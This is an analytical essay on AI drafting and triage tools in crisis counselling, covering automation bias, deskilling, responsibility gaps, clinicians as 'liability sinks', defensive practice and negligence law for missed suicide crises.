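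When 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient messages, each of the four errors got past 13 to 15 of them, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, the trade magazine Medical Economics reported. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe. Four errors are too few to rule out a difference in how often physicians catch omissions and false statements. Omissions may also have been easier to spot here than in a summary of an hour-long conversation, because the physicians were comparing each draft with a single patient message.

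In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a qualitative study, the software prompted clinicians about risk assessments they had missed, but it also recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not. Participants worried that a summary might influence the clinician's own reasoning. *Beyond human ears* adds that a tool that only records audio can't capture visible signs of distress. A clinician has to add those, and may not think to when the note already looks complete.

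Drafts can also leave out something important. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran 14,256 simulations of a user talking with an AI assistant over many sessions, some with a mental health crisis halfway through and some without. The assistant rarely gave plainly unhelpful advice, but it often left out the follow-up and planning that clinicians expected. No counsellor was involved, so these results only suggest what a draft tool might do. If a draft tool has the same weakness, the counsellor will see a warm, sensible reply that is missing an important question.

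### Accepting wrong advice

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a tool's output without the checking it needs. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two forms. A clinician may follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. A counsellor who relaxes because a triage tool raised no flag is making the second mistake.

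In an experiment on following wrong advice, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated only 46% correctly, compared with 82% when it was right.

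Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment in which clinicians assess suicide risk and some of the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. Madeira and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited. The radiology figures are a poor substitute because the two jobs differ. A radiologist has only the image, but a counsellor can ask the client another question and get a straight answer that may outweigh any score. Radiologists can also learn from later tests that a reading was wrong. A counsellor on an anonymous line may never find out what happened to the client, and so may have fewer chances to learn when not to trust the tool.

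The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. In a chat with someone in crisis, a counsellor can send an AI draft almost at once, but rewriting it keeps the client waiting.

Telling counsellors to be suspicious of AI doesn't by itself help them find mistakes. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists rated summaries of notes about an invented patient with depression. They gave lower ratings when they believed AI had written the summary, whether or not the information in it was correct. Counsellors with the same distrust would discard good drafts along with bad ones.

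The software could also withhold its prediction when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from clinicians' over-reliance but increased false negatives. That trade-off may be harder to accept in crisis work, where a false negative is a missed crisis, than in some other fields.

### Ignoring correct alerts

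People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared students at the US Military Academy with the general public, and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of software alerts in Copenhagen's emergency service from September 2018 to December 2019. The software analysed emergency calls and estimated, second by second, whether someone was in cardiac arrest. When it detected a possible arrest, it either showed the dispatcher an alert or silently recorded one, at random. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

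Among the confirmed arrests that the software had detected, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On average, the alert came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. If dispatchers had acted on every alert they saw, they would also have recognised the 22 arrests they missed despite an alert.

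The trial could easily have missed a real benefit of two or three percentage points from the alerts, because the researchers had planned it around a difference of ten. Dispatchers recognised nine in ten of these arrests without help, which left little room for improvement.

Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because 82% of those they saw were false. The researchers estimated that acting on every alert in both groups would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more arrests but send 1,519 more full emergency responses to people who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest. Obeying every alert would therefore make sense only if missing an arrest were more than about 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary response. The ratio Cerebral's staff chose for its message detector was 20, which would not be high enough.

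The emergency service let dispatchers decide on each call whether to act on an alert. It seems unfair to put all the blame on someone who ignores a correct alert when four out of five are wrong and the service allows staff to ignore them.

The closest experiment on suicide risk tested how to display an alert, not whether clinicians could recognise a wrong one. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, used a model that estimated from medical records how likely a patient was to attempt suicide within 30 days. They tested it in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where not every clinic screened all its patients for suicide risk. If the estimate was 2% or more, the clinician saw either a pop-up window or just a small notice in the patient's summary panel.

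Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%), but in only 12 of 307 visits with the notice (4%). Both groups used the same model and threshold, so the difference came almost entirely from how the warning was displayed. A supplier or service that puts a warning where few people act on it has contributed to whatever follows.

Even with the pop-up, clinicians did not choose to screen in 58% of visits, and it is hard to say whether they were wrong. The model predicted that a little over 3% of the flagged patients, or about 19 of 561, would attempt suicide within 30 days. The medical records showed no attempts in either group. The model may have overestimated the risk, or the records may have missed attempts treated at other hospitals.

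A clinician who dismissed the pop-up may have known the patient well and judged the risk correctly, or may have been too busy to read it. The software records the same click in both cases. When clinicians accepted the pop-up and chose to screen, only 63 of the 121 visits had a documented risk assessment.

### Losing the skill to check

To judge a draft, a counsellor needs their own sense of what a good reply would be, which regular use of a draft tool might strengthen or weaken. In the survey by Pham and colleagues, 70% of counsellors agreed that the tool had improved their skills, but 11 of the 20 interviewees were concerned that skills would fade. One worried that relying on the tool too much would leave them unprepared for phone calls, where they would have no draft.

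The newest counsellors agreed most strongly that the tool was teaching them something. They averaged 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.57 among those with more than three years' experience, although that group had only seven people. Beginners may well learn the most from good examples, but they are also the least able to judge whether they are learning to counsel or just to use the tool.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Van Zyl reports that after doctors had become used to AI that pointed out possible growths, their detection rate without it fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop, and spotting growths on a screen is very different from listening to someone in distress.

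Tools also fail, and then the human has to manage alone. The Copenhagen software processed only 75% of the emergency calls received during the trial because of technical downtime. In India, 9% of the counsellors surveyed mentioned technical problems such as blank responses and slow loading. An outage becomes a safety problem if counsellors have let their own skills fade.

Pham and colleagues suggest limiting how often counsellors can request a draft, or offering hints and single sentences instead of complete messages. Both would require counsellors to do more of the thinking, but it is unclear how much time the AI would still save.

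### What a real check needs

Checking uses up some of the time that a tool saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which errors and superfluous details in AI-drafted replies to patients gave physicians more editing to do. If a crisis line introduces a drafting tool and then gives each counsellor an extra conversation, the counsellors no longer have time to check the drafts. The service made that decision, even if a counsellor sends the bad reply.

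The counsellor also needs the original conversation, and should start from it when checking a summary. Reading the summary and asking whether it sounds right can reveal an invented statement, but it is a poor way to find an omission. The German email counselling system described earlier links each point in a summary to the passage it came from. This makes invented statements easier to catch, but it doesn't help with omissions because a missing point has no link.

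Counsellors could borrow the method that worked best for the AI checkers. Crisis Text Line counsellors already ask about suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to means and timing. Before approving a summary, a counsellor could find the client's answers to those four questions in the conversation and make sure each one appears in the record. This would be quicker than rereading everything and would cover the omissions that matter most. Nobody seems to have tested whether it works for humans. A clinician who receives only the summary the next morning can't make this check, which is a good reason to pass on the conversation too where privacy rules allow.

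Training should include AI drafts that contain mistakes. After a long run of good drafts, counsellors come to trust the next one, as the radiologists may have done after the first ten correct suggestions. A service could plant errors in practice drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, and show counsellors which ones they missed. This would also let the service estimate how many mistakes its counsellors catch. Neither the Indian study nor the Aselo trial provides such an estimate.

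Catching a mistake does little good if the counsellor has no authority to act on it. Madeira and colleagues observe that clinicians may feel exposed if they depart from a tool's advice without documenting why, and equally exposed if they follow it and harm results. They call for "human-in-reasoning", in which the clinician checks the output against the patient's situation and records why they followed or rejected it. Volunteers with several chats open need a simpler form of authority. They need to be able to discard a draft without justifying it, and to call a supervisor about someone the software has scored as low risk.

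Ontario's auditor found that the software did not require doctors to confirm they had reviewed an AI-written note, and recommended that suppliers add this step. That would at least record who approved the note. But if doctors have only half a minute to review a note and no transcript to check it against, the extra step may mainly make them easier to blame.

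## Can a harm occur for which no one is fairly to blame?

A counsellor who works with a triage tool can face blame whether they accept its rating or overrule it. Suppose the tool rates a texter as low risk. The counsellor, who has two other chats open, hurries through the standard questions, finds nothing alarming and ends the conversation. If the texter comes to serious harm that night, people will say the counsellor left the judgement to the software. Now suppose the tool rates the texter as high risk. The counsellor talks with them for half an hour, judges that they are in no immediate danger and doesn't ask a supervisor to send help. If the same harm follows, people will say the counsellor ignored a warning.

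Counsellors can't escape this choice by making up their minds before they look at the score. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Lawton, Morgan and colleagues point out that deciding first works only when the clinician and the software agree. When they disagree, the clinician still has to make the same choice.

Hindsight makes the choice to send a patient home look easier than it was. In the Vanderbilt trial, the model predicted that only about 3% of the patients it flagged would attempt suicide within 30 days. A clinician who saw 100 such patients and sent them all home would usually have judged correctly. If three of them later came to harm, that alone would not show that the clinician had been careless.

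Blaming anyone else is no easier. Software feels no guilt and does not change its behaviour because someone reproaches it. The people who built it never met the texter and may have had no way to know that this particular message would get a low score. Perhaps, then, nobody is fairly to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems to have had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame.

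### Control and knowledge

*The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) starts from two widely accepted conditions for holding someone responsible. The person must have had control, meaning they could decide freely and had suitable alternatives, and they must have known the relevant facts. A counsellor whose screen freezes halfway through a chat lacks control, and one whose client convincingly hides a suicide plan lacks knowledge. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person could easily have avoided it, so a counsellor who never asks about suicide can't use the client's failure to mention it as a defence.

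For ordinary machines, the two conditions make it simple to divide responsibility between operator and manufacturer. The operator learns from the manual how the machine behaves and accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine does something the manual doesn't allow for, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is solely to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

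Occasionally nobody is responsible for a harm. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. In such cases, society shares the cost, for example through taxes or insurance, instead of looking for a culprit.

Matthias feared that machines that learn would make such cases common. Applied to a crisis missed by a triage tool, his argument runs roughly like this:

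1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew enough about it.
2. A learned triage tool derives its way of scoring messages from past conversations. Nobody wrote the rule that gave this texter a low score, and if the tool is a neural network, nobody can read the rule afterwards either.
3. The supplier's programmers therefore could not foresee or prevent this low score.
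4. Nor could the service or the counsellor, because the tool scores the queue faster than any human could read it.
5. The tool is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
6. So nobody is fairly to blame for the missed crisis.

Matthias adds that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. It must therefore find another way to deal with the harm they cause.

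The third and fourth steps are the easiest to doubt in crisis work. Several of Matthias's examples are machines that keep learning while in use, such as a lift that adjusts its own program to the traffic in a building. If a supplier trains a triage tool once and leaves it unchanged, the service can test it on its own messages before relying on it. Cerebral's message detector was simpler still. Its developers could read the word list and the weight the model gave each phrase, so they could have predicted that a message saying only "tired of being alive" would not get through the filter. The argument is stronger for Crisis Text Line's neural networks, which have no such list.

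One of Matthias's examples, a system for diagnosing lung cancer, is very close to triage. Its designers made missed cancers highly improbable and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias thinks the programmer can't justly be held responsible for those false alarms if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand. In a footnote elsewhere in the paper, he calls error rates "not a useful answer" to the question of responsibility because they don't guarantee that a machine will work on a given occasion.

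It seems too quick to conclude that no one is to blame when a crisis line's tool misses someone. Suppose 1,000 people in crisis text a service each year. Tests show that its tool will miss 50 of them at one threshold and 20 at a lower one, but the lower threshold would require two more counsellors on every night shift. The service chooses the higher threshold. The people who made that choice decided that about 30 more texters a year should wait, and they ought to be able to defend that decision even though they did not choose which texters.

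The score can also show whether the service's choice of threshold mattered in a particular case. If the score fell between the two thresholds, the lower one would have caught this texter, and the service's choice helped to cause the miss. If the score fell below both, the lower threshold would have made no difference. Anyone who wants to blame the service would then need other grounds, perhaps its testing or staffing.

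### Blame falls on the nearest human

When nobody clearly deserves the blame, people tend to blame someone anyway. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to the operator of an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

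Lawton and colleagues describe a legal version in medicine. They call the clinician a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws unwanted heat away from a computer chip. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests. Usually, the software makes a recommendation, which the clinician accepts or overrides. Under national guidance in England, a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may have to answer for it in law. But the clinician often doesn't know what data the developers used or which groups of patients the tool serves badly.

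The paper compares this with self-driving cars. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before impact, so a human was formally driving but had no time to avoid the crash. Counsellors usually have more time. But if a triage tool leaves someone in the queue for 40 minutes, and they have stopped replying by the time a counsellor opens the chat, the counsellor is in much the same position as the driver.

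A texter's family may not know there is anyone besides the counsellor to ask. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that clients do not see the tools counsellors use, while clinical decisions stay with the human. The family sees a conversation with one person, with no sign that software wrote half the replies or put the texter at the back of the queue.

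Human review can also shift blame. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) describes a study of how liability should be divided when an AI agent prescribes a drug and the patient has a bad reaction. When the agent had low confidence and passed the case to a clinician, who agreed with it, some of the responsibility shifted to the clinician. That is fair if the clinician had the time and information to disagree. But if a service sends one supervisor hundreds of uncertain cases a night, the supervisor takes on blame for decisions they have little control over.

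The warnings have continued as more clinicians use AI. In *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026), Medical Protection said that clinicians risk bearing all the legal responsibility when a patient is harmed. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the matter. But the academics Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, also think that courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by defective software.

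Counsellors can still be at fault. One who skips the question about suicide because the score is low could have asked it. The liability-sink argument is strongest where the counsellor could not see the tool's mistake, had no time to look for it or was not allowed to depart from the tool's advice. For example, a volunteer who must answer people in the order the software sets has almost no control over who waits.

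The counsellor can suffer psychological as well as legal harm. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians often feel personally responsible after an incident even when the organisation was at fault, and that some develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Many also learn from what went wrong, which can help them to recover. Learning is much harder if nobody can explain the software's mistake, and the clinician may conclude only that it is safer not to use the AI.

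Part of the paper's remedy is to design software that shows the clinician what it predicts under each option, or which facts influenced it most, without making a recommendation. In crisis work, a tool might highlight the sentence that raised its estimate of risk so that the counsellor could ask about it. The counsellor would then have a real decision to make, and more reason to answer for it. This wouldn't help with the queue, where the tool acts before any counsellor is involved.

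### Replies to the responsibility gap

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) denies that medical AI creates a responsibility gap. It argues that a gap would require a machine with enough agency that it might itself be morally responsible, and that no current or foreseeable system has this. The designer is responsible for how the AI performs, and the physician for acting on its output. Some harms may still be unforeseeable, but so are some allergic reactions to drugs.

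The allergy comparison works well for a single missed crisis. A drug company may know that one patient in 10,000 will react badly without knowing which one, and people don't usually blame it if it tested the drug properly and gave a clear warning. But doctors also watch for reactions and know how to treat them. A service that never checks its unflagged messages is more like a clinic that hands out a drug and never asks how the patients are. It can't call a miss bad luck when it hasn't tried to find out how often misses happen.

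The philosopher Daniel Tigard also denies the gap, but for a different reason: he sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices. People can demand an explanation, criticise someone's attitude or impose a penalty, and one response may be appropriate when another is not. After a missed crisis, a family could demand that the service explain its threshold, and the service could demand that the supplier fix the tool, even if nobody deserved punishment. Tigard would extend some of these practices to machines too. A service can retrain a tool or stop using it, but it is hard to imagine a bereaved family accepting that as the tool answering for what it did.

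Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that there is a problem but divide it into four gaps:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for the harm. This is the gap that worried Matthias.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved can't explain to those affected why it happened. A counsellor who can't say why the tool gave a texter a low score is in this position.
- In a *public accountability gap*, the public can't get an explanation from the institutions that act on its behalf, such as the agencies behind 988.
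- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

This division is useful because a crisis service can have one gap without the others. Perhaps nobody at Cerebral deserved blame for a particular missed message. But the published account doesn't explain why the tool's threshold was so much lower than the agreed ratio implied, and the developers could have closed that gap in accountability with a few sentences. No one checked the unflagged messages for misses, either. That looks more like a gap in active responsibility, and it had nothing to do with how hard the software was to understand.

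John Danaher argues that a responsibility gap can sometimes be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails somebody, and whoever chooses has to live with that. Handing such a choice to a machine can spare people that burden. A counsellor who had to decide, several times an hour, which of six distressed people to answer first might well do the rest of the job worse. If software orders the queue, the counsellor can concentrate on the person they are helping.

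This is a real benefit for counsellors, but the argument is weaker when applied to the people who run the service, because they choose the threshold and staffing levels in advance, with time to think and consult. If six people are waiting because the service is short of counsellors, the tragic choice is a result of the budget. Blaming the software's unpredictability would then hide a decision that managers or funders could change.

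Others would close the gap by having someone accept responsibility in advance. In debates about autonomous weapons, some philosophers have suggested that a person of high enough rank could agree beforehand to answer for whatever a robot does. A crisis line's clinical director could sign a statement of the threshold and the number of misses it is likely to cause, and promise to meet the family after any serious miss. The director would then have a strong reason to test the tool thoroughly, and a counsellor who was merely nearby would be less likely to take the blame.

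But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it, and people with little power may have no real choice about agreeing. Some services might ask volunteers to tick a box accepting responsibility for every AI draft they send, which would create another liability sink. Taking responsibility in advance makes sense only for someone who can change the threshold, add staff or switch the tool off. Layered accountability, proposed by Madeira and colleagues, relies on the same connection between responsibility and control.

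These replies leave a much smaller gap than the one Matthias described. Suppose a service tested its tool on its own messages, chose a threshold it could defend, had enough staff and regularly checked for misses, but the tool still missed someone whose message showed little sign of a crisis. In that case, it seems that nobody is to blame, though the service would still owe the family an honest explanation. It is doubtful that many real misses would fit this description, given how few services have published even an error rate.

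### What clinicians say about blame

Most of this debate has taken place without the people who would be blamed. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles about chatbots acting as therapists. Responsibility and accountability came up in 31 of them, but only 11 of the 101 used empirical methods such as surveys or interviews.

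*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from one health system in the American Midwest. The researchers described invented cases, including a tool that identified patients at risk of suicide. The doctors raised both sides of the counsellor's dilemma. One psychiatrist imagined a colleague who trusted the machine and lost a patient, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." A family doctor worried about the reverse case, in which the tool flags a patient, the doctor talks to them and finds no acute danger, and the patient later dies by suicide. That case raises the question of whether the flag would be evidence against the doctor.

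Another family doctor made the more practical objection that a warning from the tool does no good if the patient needs a counsellor and the doctor has none to offer. The warning could even leave the doctor worse off, because blame requires both knowledge and control, and the warning provides only knowledge.

The interviews took place between February and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the physicians were discussing hypothetical tools. They disagreed about whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable. The study does not give the number who held each view, so it does not show how common the fear is among physicians.

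Many psychiatrists say that worry about blame affects how they treat patients, though the evidence here does not involve AI. Scognamiglio, Morena and colleagues (2023), in *Vox clamantis in deserto*, surveyed 254 Italian psychiatrists about defensive medicine, which means choosing tests or treatments partly to avoid legal trouble. In the survey, 153 (60%) said they practised it with at least half of their patients, and 138 (54%) said they advised at least half of their suicidal patients to go into hospital when the patient's mental state did not warrant it. Only 13 said they never did this.

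In the same survey, 156 of the 252 psychiatrists who answered (62%) said they had required compulsory treatment mainly because of their own legal position. Of these, 110 said they had done so with a few patients and 46 with at least half. The paper calls the practice infrequent because only 46 reported it with at least half of their patients, but that is a very high bar when the practice is forcing treatment on someone for the doctor's own protection.

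*Predictors of Defensive Practices among Italian Psychiatrists* (Morena, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2023), a second analysis of the same data, found that psychiatrists who practised defensively were no more likely than the others to have faced a complaint. They were younger, averaging 43 compared with 49, and had about five years' less experience. So fear of blame does not seem to depend on having faced a complaint. That is worrying for crisis lines, where many counsellors are new to the work.

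Scognamiglio and colleagues conclude that psychiatrists who keep up with the law on liability practise less defensively, while Morena and colleagues report from the same survey answers that they practise more defensively. A service therefore can't tell from the survey whether teaching counsellors about the law would reassure or frighten them.

The study has other limits too. The researchers distributed the questionnaire partly through social media, so psychiatrists worried about liability may have been more likely to answer, and the answers are self-reported. Above all, Italian law is unusually demanding. Under a principle called the "position of guarantee", psychiatrists must protect patients from harming themselves or others, and courts have often convicted psychiatrists over what their patients did. An American volunteer with no licence works under very different rules and may fear liability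 much less. Some defensive acts, such as an extra follow-up appointment, may help the patient.

### How fear of blame leads to needless call-outs

Fear of blame can lead a counsellor to act on a lower risk than they think is right for the client. Suppose a counsellor believes that failing to send help to someone who needs it is nine times as bad as sending police to someone who doesn't. By the reasoning Cerebral's developers used, the counsellor should send help when the risk is above 1 in 10. But the counsellor also faces the prospect of an inquiry, a lost job and years of self-reproach, which follow only if they don't act. If this makes a miss feel 49 times as bad as sending police needlessly, they will send help whenever the risk is above 1 in 50.

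Everyone between those two levels gets a visit that a counsellor thinking only of the client would not have requested. If 100 of them each have a 4% risk, the emergency services go to 100 homes to reach about four people in danger. The others may have to explain themselves to police in front of their families or neighbours, and some may spend a night in hospital against their will. They may also be less willing to tell a crisis line the truth next time.

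A flag from a triage tool can make this worse. A counsellor who decides that a texter is safe would otherwise leave a record of only their own judgement, but a flag adds a warning that they overrode, which anyone reviewing the case after a death will see. The counsellor can avoid that risk of blame by calling a supervisor every time, and the supervisor, who knows less about the texter, has the same reason to send help. Madeira and colleagues warn that false alarms can increase coercion, and say that risk scores should not become "warrants for restriction".

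Fear of blame can also contribute to missed crises. A low score gives the counsellor a defence if things go wrong, so a nervous counsellor may follow it despite their own doubts. Defensive medicine also includes avoiding risky patients. Similarly, a service that worries about blame might pass its most dangerous conversations to another line as quickly as possible, even if the texter has to start again with a stranger.

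Nobody appears to have measured whether risk flags lead crisis lines to call the emergency services more often. A large service could find out from its own records by comparing texters whose scores fell just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be in almost equal danger, so if the flagged group received many more emergency visits, the flag would be the likely reason.

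## When is a counsellor or a service liable for a missed crisis?

Counsellors have reason to dread a complaint or an inquiry, but a lawsuit over a missed crisis is difficult to win. The family would usually sue for negligence, and would have to prove four things:

- *Duty*: the counsellor or service owed the person reasonable care.
- *Breach*: their conduct fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent professional or service would have done in the same circumstances.
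- *Causation*: competent conduct would have prevented the harm.
- *Damage*: the person suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

The family must show that each of these is more likely than not. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) notes that English medical claims often fail for lack of proof, partly because the doctor knows much more than the patient about what happened. After a suicide, the person can no longer give their own account, although a text line has the messages.

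As Berz explains, English law makes a professional liable for an unreasonable choice, but not for a reasonable one that ends badly. A counsellor who asks all the standard questions about suicide and gets convincing but false answers has probably met the standard of care, even if they misjudged the risk, while one who skips the questions because three other people are waiting probably hasn't.

### Duty and causation after a suicide

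English and American law generally do not require anyone to stop a stranger from ending their life. A duty usually comes from a relationship, such as a hospital's with its patient or a therapist's with a client. A texter on an anonymous line isn't a patient. But someone who starts to help usually has to do so with reasonable care, and a line that invites suicidal people to text would struggle to argue that it owes no duty to those it answers. It is less clear whether the duty covers someone still waiting in the queue.

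In the best-known American case on unlicensed counsellors, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering free or religious counselling. A crisis line's volunteers could cite this case, but a court might treat the line differently because it presents itself as a place for suicidal people to seek help.

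Causation is difficult to establish because the person's own act comes between the counsellor's mistake and the death. Courts once tended to treat that act as the only legal cause. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a man had ended his life in a police cell although officers knew he might try. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the police liable because they had a duty to guard against that very act. It also halved the damages because he was of sound mind and shared responsibility. Many American courts make a similar exception when a hospital or therapist had taken on the person's care.

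The family must still show that competent help would probably have prevented the death. Suppose a service negligently leaves 100 people waiting, all of them die, and a prompt reply would have saved 40. On the usual test, all 100 families lose, because each death would probably have happened anyway. If it would have saved 60, every family could win. Some US states avoid this result by compensating for the lost chance of survival, but English courts have refused to do so in clinical negligence.

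A triage tool makes causation even harder to prove. In her slides *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, asks what the right comparison is when humans with AI do better than humans alone. If a service missed 10% of crises before it bought a tool and 5% afterwards, a family can't win just by showing that the tool missed their relative's crisis. They need to identify something a careful service would have done differently and show that it would probably have saved their relative.

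### Threats against someone else

In 1969 a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim or calling the police.

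Some American states now require therapists to act on such threats, others only permit it, and the Supreme Court of Texas declined to adopt the duty in 1999. Two years after *Tarasoff*, a California appeal court refused to extend the duty to suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson*, it rejected parents' argument that a psychiatrist should have warned them about the danger to their daughter. A psychiatrist can still be liable for treating a suicidal patient carelessly.

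The words "should know" matter for services that use AI. Cerebral's message detector looked for homicidal thoughts and domestic violence as well as suicidal thoughts. If such a tool flags a patient's threat against his partner and nobody reads the alert, the partner's family can argue that the service should have known. That argument would be harder to make without the tool, because the threat might have been one unread message among thousands. A *Tarasoff* claim would be weaker against an anonymous line, because the counsellor may not be a therapist and may not be able to identify the people involved.

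### Volunteers and immunity

Courts judge professionals against competent members of the same profession, so a court would probably compare a crisis volunteer with a competent trained volunteer, not a psychiatrist. The crisis line's training manual would be important evidence of what competence requires. New volunteers may get little allowance for inexperience because, as Berz explains, the law holds people to a common standard so that others can rely on it.

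US volunteers have extra protection. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields nonprofit volunteers from claims over ordinary carelessness in their role, but it doesn't protect the nonprofit itself. A summary by the Washington State Legislature describes a similar state immunity for volunteers, which generally doesn't cover gross negligence. Definitions of gross negligence vary, but it means something much worse than an ordinary mistake. A manager who left a triage tool running after learning that it missed half of all crises might be grossly negligent.

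Some states have also passed immunity laws for 988, which differ in whom they protect. Under North Dakota's law, one of the broader ones, anyone "employed or contracted" to provide a service through 988 is immune from civil damages unless their conduct amounts to gross negligence or wilful and wanton misconduct. That wording may not cover an unpaid volunteer, but a software supplier under contract might try to argue that it is covered.

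Washington's law is more detailed. In FindLaw's text of the statute, call centres and their staff are immune for decisions about dispatching help if they act in good faith and follow procedures that the state authority has approved. A second provision covers de-escalation and follow-up support under clinical supervision. Neither provision clearly covers ranking a queue of texters. A centre might also lose its immunity if it let an AI score influence dispatch without including the score in the approved procedures.

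Other laws about 988 give counsellors little protection. The Code of Virginia's *Liability for emergency calls to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* protects the communications companies that carry the calls. Wisconsin protects 911 centres that transfer callers to 988, according to Vibrant's *Wisconsin Enacts New Law Granting Liability Protections for 911 Transfers to 988*. Veterans Crisis Line counsellors, however, are federal employees, so a family would generally have to sue the United States instead of the counsellor.

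### When the counsellor follows or overrides the tool

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out eight cases, which differ by whether the AI's advice matches usual care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it. The table below applies this scheme to a clinic patient who reports suicidal thoughts but no plan, assuming that usual care is a safety plan and a phone call the next day.

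| Tool's advice | Right for this patient? | What the counsellor does | Outcome | Counsellor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Yes | Follows it | Safe | No |
| Usual care | Yes | Overrides it and books a routine appointment next month | Harm | Probably |
| Usual care | No, the patient needs hospital tonight | Follows it | Harm | Probably not |
| Usual care | No, the patient needs hospital tonight | Overrides it and arranges hospital | Safe | No |
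| Hospital tonight | Yes | Follows it | Safe | No |
| Hospital tonight | Yes | Overrides it and gives usual care | Harm | Probably not |
| Routine appointment next month | No | Follows it | Harm | Probably |
| Routine appointment next month | No | Overrides it and gives usual care | Safe | No |

In the four cases that end in harm, the counsellor's liability depends on whether they gave usual care, regardless of the tool's advice. A counsellor who wants to avoid being sued should therefore use the tool only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and ignore it when it recommends something unusual, even in the sixth case, where the unusual advice would have kept the patient safe.

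Price and colleagues expected this to change in stages. They predicted, in remarks quoted by the trade site HealthExec, that physicians will be able to defend themselves by pointing to the AI's advice well before courts penalise them for rejecting it. In the table, the seventh case would change before the sixth. However, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that a clinician who rejects a correct recommendation may already be liable for disregarding available information. Jurors may take a similar view. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which laypeople more often held physicians liable for rejecting AI advice.

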